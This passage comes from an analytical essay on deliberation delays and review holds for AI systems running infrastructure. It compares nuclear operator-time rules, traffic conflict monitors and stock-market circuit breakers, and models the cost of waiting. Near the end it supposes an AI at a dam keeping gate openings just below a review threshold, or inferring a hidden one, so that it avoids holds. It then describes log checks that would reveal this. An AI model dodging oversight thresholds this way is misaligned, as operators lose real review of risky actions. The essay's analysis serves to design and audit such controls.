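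A separate device, the conflict monitor, checks the lights themselves. If it detects greens in conflicting directions, it switches the junction to flashing signals, typically yellow for the main road and red for the side road. Monitors built to the common US standard also react to a yellow that is much too short. The minimum green is easier to change because it usually depends on settings in the controller. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, allows the monitor to start the flashing at any point in the cycle. Wisconsin's manual requires the flashing to continue even if the controller is switched off or removed, or the monitor is removed. An AI that optimises green times could therefore make traffic worse, but it could not give two crossing streams a green for long.

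A longer delay is not always safer. FHWA's *Yellow Change Intervals* warns that drivers cannot stop in time if the yellow light is too short and start treating it as part of the green if it is too long. Wisconsin DOT also bans most displays that warn drivers that the light is about to turn yellow, such as countdowns, because research found that these displays increase crashes. Operators could similarly adapt to a deliberation delay. If they knew every request would wait an hour, they might file requests early and on worse information.

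### The nuclear thirty-minute rule

Nuclear regulators start from the risk that people may act too soon. ONR expects a plant's automatic safety systems to cope with a fast-acting fault for about 30 minutes without human action. Operators may start a safety system early or repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off or weaken one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the control room learns that the safety system is needed, whereas the equivalent European guidance counts from the initiating event. International guidance suggests allowing 60 minutes for work outside the control room, since someone has to get there.

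Operators are thought to be most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when dozens of alarms may be sounding and nobody yet knows what has happened. The best-known example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. The operators misread a gauge and thought the reactor had too much water, so within about five minutes of the start of the accident they shut off one pump and reduced the flow from the other, and part of the core melted.

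Time to think might not have been enough on its own, because more than two hours passed before anyone isolated the leaking valve. Barring the operators from cutting back the emergency water would have helped more. The thirty-minute rule includes that ban as well as time to deliberate.

Concern about hasty action predates the accident. According to *Item B-17* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency had identified the need for a time criterion in 1978. Its later analysis assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 actions in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. Automating more of the operators' work would have cost an estimated $72 million across 143 plants. The benefit was so uncertain that a more detailed analysis could have changed the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.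 The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without a new requirement because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

The 30-minute figure also has little empirical basis. ONR acknowledges that it is a design principle and does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The NRC recorded that an early US effort to set time criteria went ahead despite an inadequate database. In a simulator study for the NRC, 24 groups of operators generally responded within the times in a draft standard. The draft had allocated time according to the severity of the event, but the operators' response times bore no systematic relation to severity. A regulator who gave reviewers more time for more dangerous actions would be relying on the same unsupported link between severity and response time.

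Timing the task itself makes more sense. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) sets out methods for calculating and validating the time needed for particular manual actions. ONR also allows plants to argue for less than 30 minutes when a job is simple. A crane driver, for example, is already at the controls, and the right response to any fault is to stop the crane.

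Approach locking and yellow lights delay a change so that a physical process can finish, such as a train braking or cars leaving a junction. Nobody uses that time to review a decision. The nuclear rule instead automates the first response, without delay, so that people can think while automatic systems protect the plant. A deliberation delay is also meant to give people time to think, but it holds back the action as approach locking does, which is a problem when the system is getting worse during the wait.

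Designers can often increase the time available instead. The steam generators in reactors like the one at Three Mile Island held so little water that they could boil dry in about a minute without a fresh supply. In a more common design, this takes about fifteen minutes. A water company can gain hours by building larger tanks, and a dam can have an overflow channel without a gate, which carries water away once the reservoir reaches a fixed level, whether or not anyone answers the AI's request. These measures cost more than a timer, but they also help when the AI fails or the control room is empty.

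### What happens while an action is on hold

When a reviewer stops an AI from acting, water keeps flowing and power lines keep heating up. Holding an action is also a choice, and the harm it does depends on the state the system stays in during the delay. At a junction, the light may stay red while drivers wait. At the crane, the load hangs still. At the dam, the water rises another 18 centimetres in thirty minutes, which uses up a fifth of the remaining margin.

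The dam's margin can also shrink faster than planned. If inflow rises from 700 to 900 cubic metres a second at half past two, the water will reach the crest at half past three instead of half past four. Opening the gate to 70 per cent will no longer be enough, because that releases only 700 cubic metres a second. The delay system should recalculate the time budget throughout the hold and alert the reviewer when the budget shrinks, and the AI should update its request.

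Waiting can also lead to an unprecedented state. If the water behind a dam has never been within 80 centimetres of the crest, and would rise that far during a half-hour delay, then waiting would put the dam in a state with no record, just as opening the gate would. A novelty test that examined only the AI's commands would flag opening the gate but miss the rising water. The test should compare what would happen with the action and without it.

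The worst place to pause may be halfway through a sequence of actions. Zhang and colleagues predict that an AI's switching plan could leave the grid in a safe state but break a limit along the way. For instance, an operator might disconnect one line before connecting its replacement, overloading a third line for a few seconds. That overload may be tolerable if the next step follows immediately. But if the next step is flagged as new and held for thirty minutes, the overload continues and a relay may disconnect the third line too. Reviewers should therefore examine such a sequence before its first step, and any pause within it should come only at a point where the grid can safely stay.

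## When waiting is worth its cost

A deliberation delay is worthwhile when the harm reviewers prevent is greater than the benefit lost by acting late. A small model can compare the two. No utility knows all the numbers the model needs, but rough estimates are enough to show which numbers matter most.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose an AI chooses an unprecedented action, and a rule delays the action for a time *T* while someone reviews it. The model has five other quantities, whose values here are invented.

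| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the action is harmful | 0.05 |
| *H* | Cost of a harmful action that goes ahead | 100 |
| *c* | Share of harmful actions that review catches | 0.6 |
| *E* | Loss that a good action averts if it comes in time | 20 |
| τ (tau) | Average time until a good action would come too late | 60 minutes or 2 minutes |

*H* and *E* can be in any unit, such as thousands of dollars, as long as it is the same for both.

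Without a delay, harmful actions cost *p* × *H* per action on average. Review catches a share *c* of them, so it saves *p* × *c* × *H*, which here is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100, or 3. But the action is good with probability 1 − *p*, and the delay may make it too late to avert the loss *E*. If good actions expire at random at a steady rate, the chance that one has expired after a delay *T* is 1 − e^(−*T*/τ). This chance starts at zero and reaches 63 per cent when *T* equals τ. Waiting pays when

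*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *E* × (1 − e^(−*T*/τ))

In the example, the right-hand side is 19 times the chance of being late, so that chance must stay below 3/19, or about 16 per cent. It reaches that level after a delay of about 0.17 × τ, so the longest worthwhile delay is about 10 minutes when τ is 60 minutes and about 21 seconds when τ is 2 minutes.

Reviewers will also block some good actions by mistake, and those actions then prevent no harm. If reviewers block 2 per cent of good actions, the limits fall to about 9 minutes and 18 seconds.

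The exponential curve suits cases where nobody knows when time will run out, such as a grid where another line could fail at any moment. The operators of the dam described earlier, however, can calculate when that will happen. Waiting does very little harm until then, but afterwards acting has no value. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) models both patterns, a hard deadline and a gradual decay, for statistical tests whose results lose value with time.

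### Review takes time to work

The calculation so far is based on reviewers catching 60 per cent of harmful actions however little time they have. Suppose instead that they need five minutes to reach that rate and catch nothing sooner. When τ is 2 minutes, a good action delayed by five minutes has a 92 per cent chance of coming too late, so the delay loses about 17.4 to save 3. Even perfect reviewers would save only 5. Delays shorter than five minutes catch nothing and longer ones lose even more, so no delay is worthwhile.

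Reviewers probably spot the obvious mistakes first and catch more as they get more time. The next table assumes that *c* = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−*T*/2)), with *T* in minutes, and that τ is 60 minutes.

| Delay | Harmful actions caught | Harm prevented | Loss from lateness | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 24% | 1.18 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 3 minutes | 47% | 2.33 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| 5 minutes | 55% | 2.75 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
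| 10 minutes | 60% | 2.98 | 2.92 | 0.06 |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 3.00 | 7.48 | −4.48 |

The best delay is about three minutes, but any delay up to about ten is better than none. A regulator who chose ten minutes would give up nearly all of the gain. When τ is 2 minutes, any delay does more harm than good on this curve too, because from the start each minute of waiting adds about 9.5 in losses and prevents only 1.5.

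*T* also includes the time a request spends waiting for a free reviewer. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) criticises earlier models of when an AI should ask a person for treating the penalty for asking as fixed. The true penalty is delay, which depends on how busy people are, so the decision to ask should also depend on whether the system can tolerate the wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) explains that longer reviews increase the wait for everyone because they bring reviewers closer to capacity.

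Slightly longer reviews can cause much longer delays. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and a request every ten minutes on average, reviews averaging five minutes leave requests waiting an average of five minutes for their turn. If reviews average eight minutes, the average wait rises to 32 minutes. Three more minutes of checking therefore increase the average total delay from 10 minutes to 40. The reasoning in *Queue & AI* implies that reviewers should skip an action whose risk is too low to justify delaying the others.

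Reviewers' time costs money as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for what share of an agent's actions to review when errors can spread through unreviewed ones. Under this formula, people should review about a fifth of actions if the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, nearly all if the harm is 80 per cent of that cost, and every one if the harm is higher than the cost. The formula includes a cost for each review but no deadline, so following it would mean reviewing every high-stakes action at a power station, even if the answers came too late to use.

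### Very large harms

A harmful action could cost far more than any in the record. Suppose that 1 harmful action in 1,000 costs 100,000 and the others still cost 100. Such a disaster may never have happened anywhere, but including it roughly doubles the average *H*. With *c* at 0.6 and τ at 60 minutes, that assumption alone raises the longest worthwhile delay from 10 minutes to 23.

If *H* is above about 633, a delay of any length is better than acting immediately. Refusing the action may be better than either, so this doesn't mean that operators should wait forever.

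The loss from acting too late can be just as extreme. At a dam, a wrong release could flood a town, and a late one could let the water destroy the dam. Multiplying both *H* and *E* by 1,000 leaves the longest worthwhile delay at 10 minutes, because only their ratio matters. Anyone who counts the worst case of acting but not of waiting will always favour a delay.

### Why unprecedented actions and emergencies come together

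On an ordinary day, operators have a tested response to most problems. They need an unprecedented action mainly when no tested response fits, which happens most often in emergencies, when τ is shortest.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* (1982) warned that emergencies can call for responses that nobody considered when licensing a plant. At Three Mile Island, for instance, operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen pressure to push emergency water into the reactor, before nitrogen got into the core. The plant's technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need, and the regulations at the time allowed no departures from them.

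The Commission proposed to let operators depart from their licence when public safety immediately required it and they could see no permitted action that would protect people adequately, unless there was time to amend the licence. Commission staff would not have to agree first, partly because those on site might not be qualified to judge. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) similarly requires a senior operator or another suitably licensed person to approve the departure before anyone acts, so operators get a second opinion even in an emergency, but from someone already on site.

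The same link between novelty and urgency makes averages misleading. Take 100 unprecedented actions under the gradual review curve above, with τ at 60 minutes for 90 of them and 2 minutes for the other 10. Delaying them all by three minutes would gain about 126 on the first group and lose about 124 on the second. A regulator who studied only ordinary days would see only the gain. The best uniform delay, about 80 seconds, would gain only 16 overall, while delaying just the 90 slower actions by three minutes would gain the full 126. If more than about 13 per cent of the actions were urgent, no uniform delay would produce a net gain.

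These figures assume that an urgent action averts the same loss as any other action, though it would probably avert more in an emergency. However, the AI may be more likely to make a mistake in an unfamiliar emergency. On the same review curve, a delay would become worthwhile in the two-minute case if more than 1 in 4 of the AI's choices were harmful. But an unreviewed action does more harm than good on average if its chance of being harmful is more than 1 in 6, so an AI that unreliable should not be taking the action at all, with or without a delay.

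### What people can learn by waiting

Economists have a more general argument for waiting, which is that keeping an irreversible choice open while information arrives has value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed this idea, known as quasi-option value.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could become farmland. Preserving the forest is worth 320 in total if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits to find out can still clear the land if it contains nothing valuable, for a total of 140. At even odds, waiting is worth 230 on average, while permanently committing to preserve the forest is worth 190. Clearing it immediately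 gives a certain income but rules out the 320, and in this example is also worth less than waiting. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the better immediate choice.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, similarly argued that a business should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. A dam's operators could use the same rule. A half-hour delay has quasi-option value if an engineer spends it finding out whether anyone is working in the riverbed, but not if the request sits on an unattended screen, because nobody learns anything.

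Quasi-option value doesn't always favour delaying an action. The OECD points out that climate policy is irreversible in two ways, because governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions or undo the warming that happens while they wait. Similarly, neither water released through a dam's gate nor water that flows over the top can be recovered, so opening the gate may keep more options open than waiting.

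There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than valuing the forests' other benefits properly. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up the chance to learn more was over 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvement. For an AI at a utility, rough estimates of *H* and *E* are probably more urgent than a precise quasi-option value.

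Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that whether society should delay adopting AI depends on how it can learn about the harms. If time or laboratory tests will reveal them, as Acemoglu and Lensman assumed in 2023, there is a case for delay, especially when adoption is hard to reverse. If the harms will show up only in real use, society learns nothing by waiting, and early adoption can be better.

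For example, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 20 in each of two periods but, if harmful, also does damage of 100 in each. For one period alone, using it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 1 in 5. If the first period would reveal any harm and people could then stop, that threshold rises to 1 in 3. When people cannot stop, more caution is warranted in Gans's model, though a small start can still be best. Similarly, a reviewer at the dam cannot learn by waiting how the river will respond to a larger release than any before.

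### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Under a fixed delay, an obviously safe action is held as long as a doubtful one. Wald (1945) developed an alternative for statistics in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. In a sequential test, the analyst examines the evidence after each observation and stops once it is strong enough for either answer. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential analysis*, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In a standard case with error rates of 3 per cent or less, Wald's test needs at most about 57 per cent as many as the best fixed-length test.

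Suppose a simulator can test an action in one minute, and that 90 per cent of good actions and 20 per cent of harmful ones pass. With *p* at 0.05, the odds that an action is good start at 19 to 1. The action should go ahead if the odds are better than *H* to *E*, or 5 to 1. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, to about 86 to 1. Waiting for a second, independent test would then have no benefit, because even a failure would reduce the odds only to about 11 to 1, and the decision would be the same.

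Nearly nine in ten actions would pass the first test and go ahead after a minute. If an action fails, the odds fall to about 2.4 to 1 and it should stay on hold. A second test is then useful because a pass would raise the odds to about 11 to 1. The second test has to provide new evidence, since running the same simulator again would repeat any mistake in it.

Wald's original test has no deadline. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer who watches a noisy signal and must decide whether to take something that may be good or bad before it disappears at an unknown time. The observer should take it once the probability that it is good reaches a threshold that changes over time. In several of the paper's examples, the threshold rises for most of the period and falls steeply near the end. At the last moment, the observer should take anything that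 is worth having on average.

This helps in choosing between a veto window and an approval gate. If reviewers have learned nothing by the end of the time budget, an action with odds of 19 to 1 of being harmless should go ahead, as it would under a veto window. If 1 in 5 such actions were harmful, the odds would be 4 to 1, below the required 5 to 1, so the action should not go ahead without approval.

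### Fixed and variable delays

A deliberation delay can vary with the time available. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; originally 1991) describes Protos, a medical program that keeps calculating until it estimates that the delay would harm the patient more than further calculation would help.

In one case, a patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was either heart failure, which calls for removing fluid, or low blood volume, which calls for adding it, and the wrong treatment could kill the patient. The value of treating heart failure fell as e^(−0.001*t*), with *t* in seconds, and the program Protos took 115 seconds to recommend that treatment. For a patient with much lower blood pressure, the value fell as e^(−0.008*t*), and Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds. When τ fell from about 17 minutes to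 about 2, Protos took about a quarter as long to recommend treatment.

Greater urgency did not always shorten the calculation. As a treatment loses value, the probability of disease needed to justify it changes. Sometimes this threshold moved along with Protos's estimate of the probability, so the calculation took longer. Horvitz and Rutledge found that small changes in the assumed loss from delay could change how long Protos ran and sometimes which treatment it recommended.

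A fixed delay avoids this sensitivity and is easier to inspect. It also prevents the AI from shortening its own review by reporting that a situation is urgent. A variable delay should therefore use a time budget that separate software calculates from the plant's instrument readings.

The estimate will sometimes be wrong, and one mistake loses more than the other. With the earlier figures, treating a two-minute case as a sixty-minute one and holding it for three minutes loses about 12.4. Treating a sixty-minute case as a two-minute one and skipping the review loses about 1.4. Operators should therefore skip the review if the chance that the case is urgent is more than about 1 in 10. A much larger *H* would reverse that advice.

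Some actions must be taken before even the quickest useful review could finish. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) observes that in many urgent situations, further information about how a system is changing is irrelevant or arrives too late. Delaying such an action gains nothing, so operators would have to review and authorise it in advance.

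## Trading halts

Stock and futures exchanges have imposed waits on fast trading for decades, and they time their records to fractions of a second, so researchers can study what happened around each wait. In a trading halt, an exchange stops matching buyers with sellers for a set time after prices move too far. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after Black Monday in October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost more than 20 per cent in a day. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports finance professor Hui Chen's explanation that investors could use a pause to calm down and gather information instead of trading in a panic. Supporters of a deliberation delay hope for much the same effect in a control room.

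### How halts work

Exchanges can halt the whole US stock market, a single stock or a single futures contract.

| Mechanism | What stops | Trigger | First pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All US shares | The S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| Limit up–limit down | One stock | Its best quotes stay at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
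| Stop Logic | One futures contract | Waiting orders would push the price past a set distance | 5 to 10 seconds |

The market-wide circuit breaker has two further levels. A fall of 13 per cent stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day. After 3:25 pm, with 35 minutes of trading left, only the 20 per cent level applies.

Limit up–limit down sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges reject any trade outside it. For most of the day, the band is 5 per cent either side for large companies' shares above $3 and 10 per cent for most others. It replaced a 2010 scheme, which PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes as stopping any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. One mistaken trade could stop a stock under that scheme, whereas exchanges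 now reject the mistaken trade and let the others continue.

CME, the Chicago futures exchange, uses Stop Logic to guard against chain reactions of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. Before executing such a chain, CME's software calculates how far it would move the price, and pauses trading if the move would exceed a set limit. In 2010, the limit for the E-mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500, was 6 index points, or a little over half a per cent, and the pause lasted five seconds.

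### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices had been falling all day on worries about European government debt. Shortly after 2:30 pm they began to fall faster, and within minutes both shares and futures lost more than another 5 per cent, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Sell orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, far outnumbered buy orders, and some active traders partly withdrew. One large trader only sold, and averaged 9 per cent of the volume while selling. CME Group (2010) disputed that this trader mattered much, because it made less than 5 per cent of the sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall.

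The fall ended with a chain of stop orders. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), CME's executive chairman told Congress that one order to sell 150 contracts took the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25. That triggered another order for 150, which took it to 1,056. The last six points of the fall took about 5 milliseconds. The gap between the best buying and selling prices briefly widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5.

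At 2:45:28 pm, Stop Logic paused the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could cancel or change their orders and enter new ones at stated prices, but the exchange matched no orders during the pause. Trading resumed at about 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen more than 40 points to 1,097.

Five seconds was long enough because the traders who could help were already connected, many of them were computers, and they only had to decide whether to buy at the current price, not find out why it had fallen. The pause lasted a thousand times as long as the final six-point drop. A pause can also help when nobody uses it to decide anything. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which mistaken orders arrive for a limited period, and the circuit breaker works by stopping trading for part of that period. This helps only if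 the trouble is temporary, so a short hold might outlast a faulty sensor reading but not a flooded river.

The pause may not have caused the recovery that followed it. CME credited its software with the rally, but Duffy also said that several firms started buying again once the price reached 1,056, and the low price might have attracted them even without a pause. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of high-frequency traders, found that on the three trading days before 6 May they traded in the direction of a price movement for about five seconds and against it after ten. If they did the same on 6 May, some of the selling would have reversed within seconds even without the pause.

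The best evidence for the pause is that the stock market, which had no Stop Logic, kept falling when the E-mini stopped. Some shares fell for minutes longer, a few to one penny. But those shares had other problems too, including placeholder quotes that dealers had posted at prices they never expected anyone to accept. The futures market was also still fragile after the pause. FIA, a futures industry body, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near the current price stayed much lower than before.

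### China in January 2016

Chinese regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, had lost 45 per cent over three months the previous summer. A move of 5 per cent from the previous close would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent would stop it for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5 per cent level at 1:12 pm and the 7 per cent level at 1:33, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On Thursday it reached 5 per cent at 9:42 am and 7 per cent at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed, so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule from Friday, after four trading days in which the market lost more than 10 per cent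 of its value.

The two thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they had a good reason to sell immediately. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes a similar case in New York on 27 October 1997. A 350-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for 30 minutes. When trading resumed, prices fell so quickly that the market reached its 550-point limit 24 minutes later and closed early. The market stabilized the next day, and US exchanges then widened their thresholds.

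Chen also told Vereckey that a threshold should suit the market's ordinary volatility. Chinese shares normally move more than American ones, so a 5 per cent fall is weaker evidence of panic in China. A utility that copied another plant's limits could likewise end up with limits that don't suit its own conditions. A river that often rises half a metre overnight needs a wider limit than one that rarely does.

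### The magnet effect

Investors who expect a halt may hurry to trade before it starts, which moves the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. For example, an investor who has bought $200 of shares, half of it with borrowed money, can sell as the price falls and repay the loan while the market is open. If trading stops and the shares lose more than half their value before it resumes, selling them will no longer cover the loan. This risk gives the investor more reason to sell as the price nears the threshold.

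*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2017 paper, models this problem. Two groups of investors trade one stock and disagree about how fast its eventual payout will grow. Without a halt, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. Once a halt begins, optimists can no longer hold shares with borrowed money, because they could not sell if the news turned bad. The price then has to fall to what pessimists think the stock is worth, so that they will hold the shares optimists give up.

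In a simplified version of the model, suppose optimists value the stock at 100 and pessimists at 80. If pessimists own a tenth of the wealth, the price is 98 in normal trading but has to drop by 18 when a halt begins. If they own half, the normal price is 90 and the drop is only 10. The model's effect is therefore strongest when pessimists have little money, a result Chen and colleagues call surprising.

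Because optimists start selling before the halt, the price falls further and swings more than it would without a circuit breaker, and the halt becomes more likely. The difference is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price gets closer, until it is almost certain to reach the threshold with or without the breaker. A regulator who relies on records from before a circuit breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will trip, and may set the threshold too tight.

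Halts also have some benefits in the model. A tighter threshold makes the very largest daily price ranges less likely, although it makes moderately large ones more likely. Investors as a whole tend to gain from a halt if much of the trading it prevents is speculation on mistaken beliefs, and to lose if people were mainly trading to share risk.

The researchers tested the model on E-mini prices from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the circuit breaker's threshold, price swings and trading volume both increased, and the swings grew faster the closer the market got. This fits the model, but prices swing more in most crashes, so it's only moderate evidence that the threshold caused the increases.

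Jian and colleagues had a better comparison, because China also had days without a circuit breaker when the index moved far enough to have tripped one. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold under the rule, but the distance to that level made no significant difference on days without it. Demand for quick trades rose before a halt while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same, which would help explain the jumps. But Jian and colleagues found no magnet effect in the general direction of prices or in ordinary volatility, and their data on the rule cover only four days.

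Evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. Jian and colleagues cite three studies that found no such effect, including one by Berkman and Steenbeek in 1998. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite effect, in which trading in single Chinese stocks calmed down near their price limits. A price limit forbids trades beyond a certain price without stopping all trading, so investors may fear it less than a full halt. The evidence is strong enough that a regulator should look for a magnet effect after setting a threshold, but too weak to assume there will be one.

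### The halts of March 2020 and 2026

The US market-wide circuit breaker had tripped only once before March 2020, when it tripped four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* studied those four halts using a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But the halts increased trading volume, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen most. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

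That is the most favourable evidence for market-wide halts, though a fair comparison is hard to find when every US stock stops at once. Chen, however, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the March 2020 data as the index approached the threshold, and thought trading would probably have been fine without the halts. The two views don't necessarily conflict, because a halt can help a little and still be unnecessary.

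South Korea has halted trading much more often in 2026. On 6 November, its main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8 per cent within three minutes of the market opening, and trading stopped for 20 minutes. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that this was the tenth such halt of the year. The day before, the exchange had used a milder measure called a "sidecar". The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes how it suspends program trading (baskets of orders that computers place) for five minutes after an index of share futures has been down at least 5 per cent for a minute.

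Prices fell because investors feared that the US midterm election results would slow the construction of AI data centres, and the sidecar could not remove that fear. In September, Im (2026) had already reported growing doubts about the measure in *Do Korea's sidecars still work?*. By Chen's reasoning, ten full halts in a year suggest that even an 8 per cent threshold is too tight for such a volatile market.

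### Where the comparison with infrastructure fails

A trading halt stops the process causing concern, because the E-mini's price cannot fall while CME matches no orders. Delaying an AI's command to open a gate stops only the command, and the reservoir keeps filling.

Markets resemble a physical network more closely when one exchange slows trading and the others continue as normal. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in some falling stocks. Orders may have moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers, much as current shifts onto neighbouring lines when one disconnects. The CFTC and SEC reported that some people blamed the slowdown for deepening the falls, while others thought it had attracted buyers. Duffy also blamed the slowdown, and recommended that all exchanges use the same circuit breakers.

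When a trading halt applies everywhere, no trader gains by acting while the rest wait. During a deliberation delay at one dam, conditions at other dams, customer demand and the weather could still change. An exchange also has far more people who can respond. More than 250 firms were active in the E-mini during the hour of the flash crash, and any of them could have entered an order during the pause, whereas a useful response at the dam may depend on whether one engineer is awake.

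Missing a trade is usually less serious than missing the right moment to open a gate. Someone who wanted to sell at 10:00 can normally sell at 10:15, though perhaps at a worse price. Exchanges can also undo trades, as they did with nearly 21,000 after the flash crash because the prices were clearly wrong, whereas nobody can undo a release of water. Yet the magnet effect, where it exists, arises because investors dread even a short time without trading, so a delay can change behaviour even when most of what it prevents can be done later.

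The triggers also differ. A share index is one public number, so anyone can calculate how far it is from the threshold, whereas deciding whether an action is unprecedented requires a judgement about which records are relevant. But a 7 per cent fall triggers a halt whether investors are panicking or responding sensibly to terrible news. Chen therefore recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorder as well as the price level.

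Most halts also start only after the price has fallen, whereas a deliberation delay has to start before the action takes effect. Stop Logic is the closest match to such a delay, because it calculates what a chain of waiting orders would do to the price before any of them goes through. CME can calculate this accurately because it holds all the orders, but a dam's operator would have only an estimate from a simulator.

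### What utilities could borrow

The most useful idea to copy is an automatic trigger that works outside the AI. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested safeguards in a simulated market with hundreds of agents built on language models. It concludes that fast safeguards should follow fixed rules and run outside the language model. In calm hours, when any halt was a false alarm, a threshold of three standard deviations halted trading by 400 agents using DeepSeek's model an average of 0.6 times an hour. Raising the threshold to five cut this to 0.2. With agents using Google's Gemini, which bought when prices dipped and so moved the market more, the figures were 2.4 and 1.5. A utility that replaced its AI model would therefore have to retest its thresholds.

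The same simulation shows why the response to a trigger matters. An agent that had lost 3 per cent of a full position stopped trading, which kept its sales from deepening the fall. If every agent had instead sold its shares on reaching the limit, the safeguard could have caused a crash. Batteries on a power grid pose a similar risk. If one fault makes hundreds of them disconnect at once, the grid loses their power when it needs it.

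First pauses should be short, because a mistaken five-second pause does so little harm that it can be allowed to happen often. Stop Logic paused CME's markets 77 times in 2010, including eight times in share-index and other equity contracts. A plant could begin with the one-minute simulator test described earlier and call a person only if the action fails it. China's experience suggests setting a wide gap between the thresholds for the first response and the most severe one, so that a small further change doesn't shut the AI out for the day while operators are still working out what happened.

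The Korean sidecar is a good model for infrastructure because it suspends program trading while other trading continues. A plant could similarly suspend its AI for a few minutes but leave operators free to act by hand, so they could still respond to a rising river. That assumes someone on duty still knows how to run the plant without the AI.

Publishing the thresholds lets operators plan and inspectors check compliance, but it also lets everyone adjust their behaviour to them. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) warns that a halt with a known boundary can concentrate trading just before it. At the dam, suppose any command to open the gate beyond 50 per cent has to wait half an hour. An AI that has learned that waiting can cause problems might open the gate to 49 per cent earlier than it otherwise would, in case the water level needs to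 be lower later. That could be sensible preparation, but it could also flood a field unnecessarily. Keeping the threshold secret would not help for long, because the AI could infer it from which commands were delayed.

An inspector could check the command log for signs that the AI is staying just under the limit to avoid holds, such as a cluster of openings just below 50 per cent. Counting holds would not reveal this, because the behaviour reduces their number. In a market, prices may move towards the threshold and cause more halts than past records predict, whereas an AI at a plant may learn to avoid holds and cause fewer. A regulator should therefore treat the first threshold as provisional and review it after the AI has operated under it for a few months.

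## Two-person rules

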